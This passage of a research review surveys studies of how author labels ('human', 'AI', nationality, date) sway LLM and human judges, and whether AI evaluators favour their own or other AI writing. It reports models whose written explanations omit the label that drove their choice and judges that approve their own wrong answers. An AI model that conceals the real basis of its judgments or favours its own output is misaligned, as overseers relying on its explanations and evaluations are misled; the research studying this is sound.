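| Models | 37.1% | 28.9% (11 of 38) | 63.9% (23 of 36) |

The models chose the faulty text more than twice as often when it had the human label. In some explanations, they praised the text for things it had not done. GPT-4o Mini, for example, wrote that the text successfully left out the letter "e" throughout. Language models are known to be poor at tasks involving individual letters, so they may rely more on the label when they can't reliably check the rule. The 35-point swing is no larger than the models' average for all thirty styles, so a checkable rule didn't make the judges less biased, but it didn't make them more biased either.

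People moved in the opposite direction, and Haverals and Martin conclude that they kept judging by the rule. That reading is generous, because nearly half of the people in the blind condition picked the text that broke the rule. Many of them either didn't check or didn't care. The drop from 12 people to 6 is also small enough to be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that a human label did not make people more forgiving of the errors.

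### The reasons models gave

The models had to explain each choice, and Study 2 produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same judge discussed the same two texts under correct and then reversed labels. Haverals and Martin sorted the arguments into six criteria. Coders who weren't told which labels the judge had seen recorded which criteria each explanation used and whether it praised or criticised each text on them.

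Two researchers coded 98 of the pairs to test the scheme. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then coded all the pairs, and a criterion counted only if at least two of the three models agreed on it. A reversal meant that the same criterion appeared in both explanations but favoured a different text in each.

| Criterion | Pairs that used it in both explanations | Share that switched sides |
|---|---|---|
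| Vocabulary, spelling and sound | 5,056 | 31.4% |
| Compliance with a formal rule | 1,204 | 30.1% |
| Fit with the genre | 2,854 | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 1,364 | 25.4% |
| Originality | 260 | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 1,057 | 9.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4's comments on the science fiction pair are typical of a reversal. When the labels were correct, it praised Queneau's invented words, such as "astrohelicoptering", as signs of real imagination. When the labels were swapped, it called the same words excessive and distracting. For every criterion, at least 85% of the reversals favoured the text with the human label.

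The figures for clarity and rule compliance are more dependable because the two researchers usually agreed on whether an explanation had used these criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.7 for both. The researchers agreed much less about originality (0.27) and natural voice (0.34).

The labels rarely changed which text judges considered clearer, but they do seem to have affected whether judges mentioned clarity at all. Among pairs of explanations where at least one mentioned clarity, 43% mentioned it only under reversed labels and 15% only under correct labels. The AI texts were generally easier to read than Queneau's experiments, so judges seem to have brought up clarity when they picked the AI text and left it out when they didn't. Originality, which tended to favour Queneau, shows the opposite pattern.

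In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash also misapplied the new criterion. It compared Wright's haiku with one by Mistral Nemo, a small model. When the labels were correct, it chose Wright's for its imagery, with no mention of syllables. When the labels were reversed, it chose Mistral Nemo's on the grounds that it followed the five-seven-five syllable pattern more closely. But Wright's haiku follows that pattern exactly, and Mistral Nemo's has four lines.

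The models' explanations can't show that the label changed their choices by changing how they applied their standards. The prompt told each model to put its choice on the first line and explain it afterwards, so every explanation was written to fit a choice already stated. The data look like justification after the fact. At least one criterion switched sides in 96% of cases where the choice changed, compared with about 1% where it stayed the same. If the models had been reassessing each criterion separately, criteria should have switched more often without changing the overall choice. Haverals and Martin make the same caution, and treat the explanations as a record of how the bias appears in writing.

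Explanations can also leave out the label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose one story from each of 100 pairs. A sentence after each pair attributed one story to a human author and the other to an LLM. Swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 7 to 45 points, always in favour of the human label. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, had the largest shift, yet only 1.5% of its explanations mentioned the source. The other five models never mentioned it, though four of them shifted by 11 to 25 points. Someone auditing these models by reading their explanations would have missed the bias.

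The order in which a judge works may affect how sensitive it is to labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), judges of summaries first wrote notes with supporting passages, which they could not edit, and then scored and ranked the texts. Their rankings and explanations were markedly less sensitive to labels than when the judge chose first.

### Other texts, ratings and newer models

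The models may have recognised *Exercises in Style*, which is a well-known book. The instructions named Queneau as the author of the original story in every condition, including the blind one. Among the human participants, 8% had read the book and another 23% had heard of it. Excluding both groups hardly changed the human swing (13.4 points instead of 13.7), but there is no equivalent check for the models. Recognition could shrink the effect if a model disregarded a false AI label on a passage it identified as Queneau's, or enlarge it if his name on a true label led the model to draw on decades of praise for the book.

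The preference for human labels doesn't depend on Queneau. The six models in Marioriyad and colleagues' study swung by an average of 21.5 points on far less famous stories, close to the 20 to 24 points in Haverals and Martin's repeats without Queneau's name. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) used three new Italian stories that ChatGPT had written in the style of Roald Dahl. Four models filled in 3,600 questionnaires about the stories after reading that the author was a human, an AI or both together. They rated the same stories higher when told that a human had written them, alone or with an AI, than when told that an AI had written them alone.

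This study also addresses the problem of forced choice, because the models rated one story at a time on five- or seven-point scales. Even a slight preference can change which text a model chooses, so a 34-point swing in choices doesn't mean that the models thought the AI texts were much worse. The ratings show that the preference doesn't come only from having to pick a winner.

The even split in the blind condition is also atypical. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most measures, but an LLM judge that saw no author labels strongly favoured the AI stories. If the pattern across Queneau's styles holds elsewhere, labels would change fewer of such a judge's choices.

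Human reactions also vary, so 13.7 points is not a fixed standard for comparison. PsyPost describes a series of experiments in which thousands of readers consistently rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower when they thought a machine had written them. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), poems scored 0.81 points higher out of 7 when participants were told they were by named poets rather than an AI program. As with Queneau's name, this comparison can't separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of a poet's name. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect in short fiction, where stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label.

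GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were already old when these experiments appeared, and the newest judges in Haverals and Martin's study date from 2025. The closest test of current models is Popov's second study, in which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 90 AI-written essays, reports and academic texts under different filenames. On a scale out of 10, all three scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI model than when it named a person. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favoured the human names on all 30 topics, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 26.

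Claude's preference is less clear than this suggests, because in the first study it favoured the AI names by 0.12 points on the four documents Popov wrote himself. None of these texts was fiction, and a filename is a weaker signal of authorship than a label above a story.

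## Claims, health information and arguments with a named source

Fiction has no right answer, so the preference for stories labeled as human-written could mean that evaluators rely on the label when they have little else to judge by. Political statements, medical answers and arguments give evaluators more to check. Four studies changed the stated source of such texts. Most of the effects are smaller than those for fiction, but a few labels reversed the verdict.

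### Agreement with political statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral write and judge political statements. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0% to 100%, once with no source and once with each of nine sources: "a person", a person from each of France, China and the United States, an LLM, and each of the four models by name.

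When no source was named (the blind condition), the models' average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge, and usually near 95%. Naming an LLM as the author changed a judge's average by less than one percentage point, whereas naming a person from China could change it by much more. The table gives both changes relative to the blind condition.

| Judge | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", international politics |
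|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed most when they saw no source, slightly less when told the author was "a person" and least when told it was an LLM. o3-mini's agreement rose under both labels, by 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for an LLM. All these shifts are statistically significant, but with thousands of ratings per label, even a trivial shift would be significant. The scores were also so close to 100% that no label could have raised them much.

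The two columns of the table cover different topics, but the Chinese label also had a larger effect overall. It lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 points, about twelve times as much as the LLM label did. The effect was strongest for Taiwan and Ukraine, while on Gaza Deepseek Reasoner agreed 1.17 points more with the supposed Chinese author.

A small average shift like this can include complete reversals of individual ratings. Deepseek Reasoner rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It rated a pro-Ukrainian statement that it had written itself 95% under the first label and 15% under the second. If 7% of statements fell by 85 points and the rest did not change, the average would drop by about 6 points.

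Deepseek Reasoner's explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models judged the statements from the viewpoint they expected the author to hold. They also suggest that training may have rewarded models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects. On either account, the 0% may mean that the statement seemed out of character for its author, rather than that it seemed wrong.

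The labels "a person" and "an LLM" mattered so little perhaps partly because neither suggests an official position on Taiwan, whereas the name of a particular AI can. Deepseek Reasoner gave another pro-independence statement by Grok 2 a score of 50% when no source was named, and 0% when told that Deepseek Reasoner had written it.

In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale recommended using LLMs to assist reasoning but never as judges. The nationality results give this advice some support, at least for political content, but the human and AI label results would not justify such a strong rule on their own.

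### Trust in answers to health questions

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured trust instead of agreement. They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each, matched in length and format. They then showed each answer with either a human or an AI label, regardless of who had written it.

Forty people, nearly all without a medical background, each read 12 answers and rated them from 1 to 5 on several aspects of trust. No one saw the same answer under both labels.

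| Actual source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Overall, trust averaged 3.80 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label, a gap of 0.13 points, or a Cohen's *d* of only about 0.2. Sun and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.23 and 0.39 from different statistical tests, and call the 0.23 effect medium.

The actual source affected trust more than the label did, and in the opposite direction. Participants trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62). GPT-4o's answers still scored higher on average when both sets were correctly labelled.

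Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then did the same task. All eight gave answers higher trust ratings when they were labeled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The models also gave higher trust ratings to the GPT-4o answers than to the professionals'. Sun and colleagues plot the models' average ratings but don't give the numbers, so their study is better evidence for the direction of the effect in models than for its size.

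The human label is harder to interpret because one description of the materials words it as "Human Authored" and another as "Human Professionals", which would also tell readers that the author was qualified. The trust score averages 13 items, including how easy the answer is to read, which a label is unlikely to affect. Including such items may have made the label's effect on trust look smaller.

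### Eye movements, attention weights and uncertainty

Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes as they read. People looked more at the label when it named a human as the source, and more at the answer when it named an AI. The human label may have reassured them, and the AI label may have made them check the text more carefully. The eye movements don't prove this, since people can look at something for longer without letting it affect their rating.

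The nearest equivalent for the models was attention weights. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and in each layer, attention weights set how much information each position takes from the tokens before it. Commercial services rarely expose these weights, so the measurements come from six open-weight models, only two of which were among the eight judges.

Sun and colleagues took the weights in the last layer at the moment when the model gave its rating. They calculated the attention per token for the label and for the answer:

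attention density = total attention on a region / number of tokens in the region

They then divided the label's density by the answer's and took the logarithm. Suppose a label of 10 tokens gets 5% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens gets 40%. The densities are 0.005 and 0.002, so the ratio is 2.5 and its logarithm is 0.92. A positive figure means the label gets more attention per token than the answer. In this example, the answer as a whole still gets eight times as much attention as the label.

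The figure was positive for every model and label, and higher for the human label than for the AI label. This resembles the pattern in people's eye movements, but a follow-up test gives reason to doubt that attention to the label produces trust. In that test, a meaningless tag in the label's place drew the most attention. If attention produced trust, the tag should have received the highest ratings, but its ratings were close to those for the human label.

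Attention in the last layer is also hard to interpret because earlier layers may already have copied information about the label into the positions of the answer's tokens. Attention to the answer would then carry some of the label's influence too. Attention weights can show where a model drew information from at one step, but not whether that information changed the rating. The evidence that the label affects the rating comes from swapping the label and seeing the rating change. Sun and colleagues describe the weights as correlates and suggest removing or moving the label's tokens, then checking whether attention and ratings change together.

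They measured uncertainty from the probabilities that a model assigned to the five possible ratings, using Shannon entropy:

*E* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), summed over the ratings *y* = 1 to 5

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one rating and highest when all five ratings are equally likely. Entropy was generally higher under the AI label, while the human label and the meaningless tag gave similar values.

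Higher entropy could be a by-product of lower ratings. A model that gives an answer a 4 with 90% probability and a 3 with 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and an expected rating of 3.9. If the AI label changes those probabilities to 60% and 40%, the entropy rises to 0.67 and the expected rating falls to 3.6. The model has shifted some probability from one whole-number rating to the next, and may not be less certain in any broader sense.

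The meaningless tag is more useful as a stand-in for a blind condition. Trust ratings and entropy under the tag were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, which suggests that the models penalised AI-labelled answers more than they rewarded human-labelled ones.

### Experts, humans, LLMs and unknown authors

A source label can also indicate that a text's author is an expert or is unknown. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested the effect of such labels on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. A sentence after each pair attributed the two texts to different sources, which the researchers then swapped.

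The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose the first text when that text had the first-named label than when the labels were swapped.

| Judge and task | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 6 | 22 | 5 |

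For each judge and task, the human label beat the LLM label, and both beat "an unknown source". But the individual figures for factual answers are weak evidence. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of four choices, and a net change of five or fewer is not statistically significant at the 5% level, even if no choice moved the other way. All twelve shifts are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, although they are not independent because they share texts and judges.

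Marioriyad and colleagues rank "a human expert in the field" highest, based on one comparison. When GPT-4o judged factual answers, the expert label beat the unknown source by 18 points, while the plain human label beat it by 7. They did not test the expert and human labels directly against each other.

The bottom of the ranking also needs careful interpretation, because labeling a source "unknown" is different from giving no label. The prompt described both the unknown-source text and the LLM text as "generated", but the human text as "written". Mentioning an author without identifying one may also seem suspicious.

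Dates had a larger effect than authors on how the models judged factual answers. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points towards an answer dated 2025 over one dated 1950, and Gemini's by 16. Part of this shift may be reasonable, since a judge that can't check the facts in a scientific explanation has good reason to trust a recent one more. For stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

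### Labels missing from the explanations

The judges in *The Silent Judge* had to state each choice before giving a brief reason for it, as with the literary judgments. There were 100 explanations for each of 34 combinations of judge, task and labels, and none mentioned an author label or a date. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

The later study of six judges by Marioriyad and colleagues also found that judges rarely mentioned the source when explaining their decisions on factual questions. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, mentioning it in 2% of its explanations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B each favoured the human label over the LLM label by 6 or 7 points.

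Some of the same judges often mentioned other labels. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the date in 57%. It also mentioned labels describing the authors as black or white in 46%, although swapping them shifted its choices by only 3 points. On stories, education labels shifted Qwen3's choices by 74 points, but it mentioned them in only 13% of its explanations. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label affects its choices.

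Judges' explanations usually leave out the label, but Deepseek Reasoner's remarks about Chinese authors are another exception. A judge may mention relying on a label when the label seems relevant to the task, and leave it out when it has only made one text seem a little better. If so, an auditor who reads explanations would catch some of the largest effects but miss the small, general preference for human authors.

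### Logical errors in news comments

The main evidence against a large label effect comes from *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), which asked people and models to judge whether arguments were logical. The arguments were comments on 48 news articles about fairly neutral subjects. Each article had one sound comment and one with a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or an appeal to tradition. People had written all the comments with AI assistance.

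The 505 American participants each rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments from 1 to 5. One group saw no source label. The other four groups each saw one label, which attributed all the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the comments three times under each label, with nearly the same instructions as the participants.

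| Evaluator | Sound: no label | Sound: human | Sound: AI | Fallacy: no label | Fallacy: human | Fallacy: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 |

The human label made people much more forgiving of bad arguments, raising their ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points compared with no label. The "human with AI assistance" label had almost the same effect, while the AI label made no reliable difference to ratings. Participants who saw the human or "human with AI assistance" label also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests they checked the arguments less closely. Their confidence in their ratings hardly changed.

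The models distinguished good arguments from bad ones under every label, and on this study's task they were clearly more robust to the labels than people were. The gap between GPT-5.2's average ratings for sound and fallacious comments stayed between 0.65 and 0.80 points across the five conditions, and Gemini's stayed between 1.17 and 1.34. Claude's varied a little more, from 0.49 to 0.78, but the differences were not statistically significant. For people, the gap fell from 1.47 points with no label to 0.42 with the human label.

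Nahar and colleagues conclude that source-label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human weakness. They found no significant difference between any two labels for any model in the main analysis, but their tests could easily have missed a typical effect of 0.2 points. They calculated that they needed 470 people for a 95% chance of detecting a small effect of the label on people's sensitivity to fallacies, but report no such calculation for the models. Each model rated only 48 sound and 48 fallacious comments per label, and the tests had to correct for many comparisons. Claude's ratings of sound comments were 0.33 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, and even this difference was not significant.

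There are good reasons to think such an effect exists. When Nahar and colleagues analysed the three models together, the label had a significant overall effect, though it explained only about 2% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. They repeated the test with two other prompts, one that asked for step-by-step analysis and one that told the model it was an expert in logic. In all 18 combinations of model, prompt and type of comment, the average was lower with the AI label than with the human label, by about 0.19 points. These 18 results are not independent, because they use the same comments, but random noise would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

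Under the main prompt, average scores also fell as the AI's stated role grew. Across the three models and both types of comment, they were 2.94 for a human, 2.87 for a human with AI assistance, 2.77 for an AI with human assistance and 2.74 for an AI. The unlabelled average was 2.90, so most of the gap between the human and AI labels came from lower scores under the AI label, as the results with the meaningless tag suggested for health answers. Among human evaluators, nearly all of the gap came from higher scores under the human label.

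A gap of 0.2 points is 5% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. It is larger than the 0.13 points by which the human label raised people's trust in health answers on a similar scale, which Sun and colleagues present as a robust label effect. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. *Label Over Logic* provides good evidence that the labels did not stop these models from separating sound arguments from fallacies, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the labels.

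This matters for Nahar and colleagues' proposal to use LLMs to check human readers' biases. Their data support the proposal for fallacious comments, where the average gap in ratings between human and AI labels was 0.14 points for the models and 0.82 for people. People rated sound comments almost equally under the two labels, while the models rated them 0.27 points lower on average under the AI label. If that difference holds up in a larger sample, the models would catch bad arguments that people excuse because a human supposedly wrote them, but would also mark down good arguments credited to an AI.

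## How AI evaluators rate their own work and that of other AIs

AI evaluators tend to mark a text down when it is labelled as AI-written, but without labels they often prefer AI writing to human writing. To show this preference, researchers have to compare texts that actually have different authors, and these may also differ in quality. Much of the dispute over whether models favour their own work is about how to correct for those differences.

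### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs choose an item more often when an LLM has described it. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote competing versions. For a product, the model received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advert. For a paper, it received everything except the abstract, along with a word limit, because its abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the human ones. For a film, it received only the title and year.

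Each model then read two descriptions of the same item, with no mention of who had written them, and recommended a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to purchase. Every pair appeared in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six of them for each type of item, did the same task for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Writer | LLMs chose the LLM's text | People chose the LLM's text |
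|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which humans prefer the LLM's text as an upper limit on how much better that text could really be. They count only the LLM evaluator's preference above that rate as bias. By that standard, the bias is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product adverts, 12 for its film summaries and zero for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

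Six people per type of item are a weak basis for an upper limit, and Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary. The people could also say that they had no preference, so 36% doesn't mean that they chose the human advert 64% of the time. A model's preference isn't necessarily a mistake just because people don't share it. A shopper may enjoy a lively advert, while a model picking a product for someone may have good reason to prefer one that lists the features plainly. The film summaries are the weakest evidence, because a model that knows only the title and year may include different parts of the plot from the human author.

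Poor human writing is a less likely explanation. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), the same team's response to a published commentary, points out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. The research assistants' choices support this for products, since they picked GPT-4's advert only about a third of the time.

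The models' preference could be even stronger than the table suggests, because some of them tended to pick whichever text came first. GPT-4 picked the first text for 73% of films. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the LLM's text in 90% of the remaining cases. With each pair shown in both orders, that model would choose the LLM's text only 58% of the time.

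### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a similar test on 2,245 real résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs were in wide use. They deleted the summary at the top of each résumé and had nine models write a new one from the rest. A model then compared two summaries of the same candidate, usually its own and the human one, and picked the stronger. It saw only the summaries, without labels.

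Their measure of bias is a difference between two selection rates:

bias = P(chosen, if the judge wrote it) − P(chosen, if someone else wrote it)

Since the judge always picks one of the two, a bias of 82 points means it chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

Xu and colleagues then tried to remove differences in quality with a regression that controlled for features such as length, tone, word choice and similarity to the rest of the résumé. A coefficient β gives the remaining advantage of the judge's own summary on a logarithmic scale, and converts back into a difference in rates:

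bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

GPT-4o's β of 2.3 gives a bias of 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, or 82 points. The five largest models had biases of 67 to 82 points, while Mistral 7B had 28 and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had about 12. The controls are only proxies for quality, since two summaries can have the same length and tone and still not be equally convincing. Xu and colleagues therefore also had people compare some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better.

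The title describes this as self-preferencing, but the comparison with human text can't distinguish a preference for one's own writing from a preference for LLM writing in general. That would require GPT-4o to compare DeepSeek-V3's summaries with the human ones too. If it also chose those 91% of the time, it would make no difference whether GPT-4o itself had written the summaries. Xu and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they had three of the models compare their own summaries with each other's. All three preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries whenever those were an option. DeepSeek-V3 preferred them to GPT-4o's by 28 points and to Llama's by 69, while GPT-4o preferred them to its own by 39 points and Llama preferred them to its own by 7.

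With the controls for quality, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries by 12 to 16 points, but the other two models showed little self-preference. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments to control for quality, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for itself over another LLM. Most of the 67 to 82 points therefore probably reflects a shared preference for LLM prose.

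In a more realistic test, where the model only polished the human summary, the preference for LLM prose was generally smaller but still above 90 points for some models. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Each simulated pool contained five candidates, each entered twice, once with each summary, so the advantage could be smaller in a real pool of different people.

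Telling the judge not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumé reduced the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues attribute the reduction to weaker self-recognition. But the instruction was also to focus only on the quality of the content, which may have made the judge pay less attention to polish, regardless of who supplied it.

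A majority vote with two very small Llama models did better, reducing GPT-4o's bias to 30 points. But adding two voters who choose at random always halves the bias, in this case to 41 points. A vote of this kind mostly adds noise to the decision, which also makes a judge worse at choosing the better candidate.

### Why AI prose gains and the AI label loses

These results are consistent with the penalty on AI labels, because Laurito and Xu and their colleagues varied the actual source and showed no labels, while the earlier studies varied the stated source. A judge can prefer the way an LLM writes and still mark a text down when told an LLM wrote it. Suppose a judge scores a human advert at 6.0 and an LLM's advert at 6.5 when neither has a label, and an AI label lowers the score by 0.3 points. The labelled LLM advert would score 6.2 and still win, but a penalty of 0.8 points would bring it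 down to 5.7, below the human advert.

In the health study by Sun and colleagues, the models preferred GPT-4o's answers but also preferred answers labeled as human. In Haverals and Martin's second study, correct labels turned a slight overall preference for the AI retellings into a preference for Queneau's.

An applicant who has an LLM write the summary and doesn't disclose it therefore benefits from the prose and avoids the penalty for the AI label. Neither the product study nor the résumé study shows what would happen if the applicant disclosed it.

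### Self-recognition, correct answers and hard questions

Self-preference, which is narrower than a preference for LLM prose, means that an evaluator scores its own output above equally good output from others, including other LLMs. An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. According to a summary by Xu and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent distinguish their own text from other text, and that models better at this also favoured their own text more. If recognition is the cause, disguising the author should reduce the bias. But the correlation could have another cause, such as a distinctive style that makes a model's text both easier for it to recognise and more likely to get a high score from it. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in the same year that judges favour text with low perplexity,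 meaning text that the model can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

A more basic objection is that some models favour their own answers because those answers are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program or an answer key can show whether an answer is correct. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. They saw each pair in both orders, without author names.

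Models that solved more problems favoured themselves more, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three types of task, and they were also more accurate judges. To see whether the preference was justified, Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. They calculated two shares for each judge:

legitimate share = cases where the judge chose its own correct answer / all cases where it chose its own answer

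harmful rate = cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer / all cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 97%, meaning that its own answer was correct in 97% of the cases where it preferred that answer. But its harmful rate was 86%, meaning that it preferred its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong. The two figures are compatible because their denominators differ. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 96 of 100 cases and the wrong one in 4. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 3 of the 4, its legitimate share is 96/99, or 97%, and its harmful rate is 3/4, or 75%.

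Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were wrong less often but tended to have a higher harmful rate, particularly in maths and factual questions. They see this as a possible safety problem for AI oversight. The harmful rate doesn't show that evaluators approve their own mistakes because the mistakes are theirs, though approving them is a problem whatever the reason. A model that misreads a maths problem when solving it will probably misread it again when judging, and would then approve the same wrong answer from anyone. The harmful rate also fell when the judge wrote out longer reasoning before its verdict, which would fit this explanation, since more careful work can catch a repeated error.

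In a related 2026 argument, Roytburg and colleagues attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, according to Chae and colleagues. A judge often can't tell which answer to a hard question is better. The questions a model gets wrong are disproportionately hard, so a test that collects a judge's errors on those questions will find many cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer, whether or not authorship affects its choices.

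### Selections with no writing style

Chae and colleagues avoided the problem of style by having models judge work that contained none of their own writing. They started with 200 sentences from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Ten models each selected 20 sentences as the most useful for writing one story, and did so 30 times, producing 300 sets of story elements but no stories.

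A judge could not recognise its own phrasing in these sets, but each model made characteristic choices. A simple classifier that compared each set with the most similar others identified the model that had chosen it 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The judges could in principle have noticed these patterns too.

The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, whether the elements depended on each other ("dimensionality") and whether they made a story worth telling ("tellability"). Each model scored every set three times without being told its source. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average than other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but Grok 4.3 scored its own sets 0.67 points lower than other models' sets, and the smaller of two Qwen models scored its own 0.90 points lower.

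These raw gaps are poor evidence of favouritism, because Kimi K2.6's sets also got some of the highest scores from nearly every other judge. If a model's sets are really a point better than average, a fair judge will score them a point higher even when that judge happens to be the model itself. Chae and colleagues corrected for this with the following regression:

score = β₀ + β_S · self + judge + selector + set

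Here, *self* is 1 when the judge is scoring a set it chose and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for some judges being stricter than others, the selector term for some models choosing generally better sets, and the set term for each set being scored many times. β_S is how much extra a judge gives its own sets after adjusting for these three terms.

With all ten judges, β_S was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their scores on two neighbouring numbers for every criterion. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score can appear to favour itself in this regression, because it doesn't mark down its own sets when other judges do.

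Dropping two judges after seeing their scores can decide the result, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the size of the self effect vary from judge to judge. The estimate stayed at 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so the average was no longer distinguishable from zero. The self effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges, a large spread that suggests some judges favour their own sets while others mark them down. The evidence is against a general self-preference in this task, but it doesn't rule out self-preference in particular models.

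Chae and colleagues also see the result as evidence against the perplexity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, yet judges did not rate them higher on average. This is a weak test, since every judge read the same 200 sentences and only the combinations differed. They think the pattern of choices was too faint for the judges to recognize as their own, but they did not test this by asking the judges to pick out their own sets.

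### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

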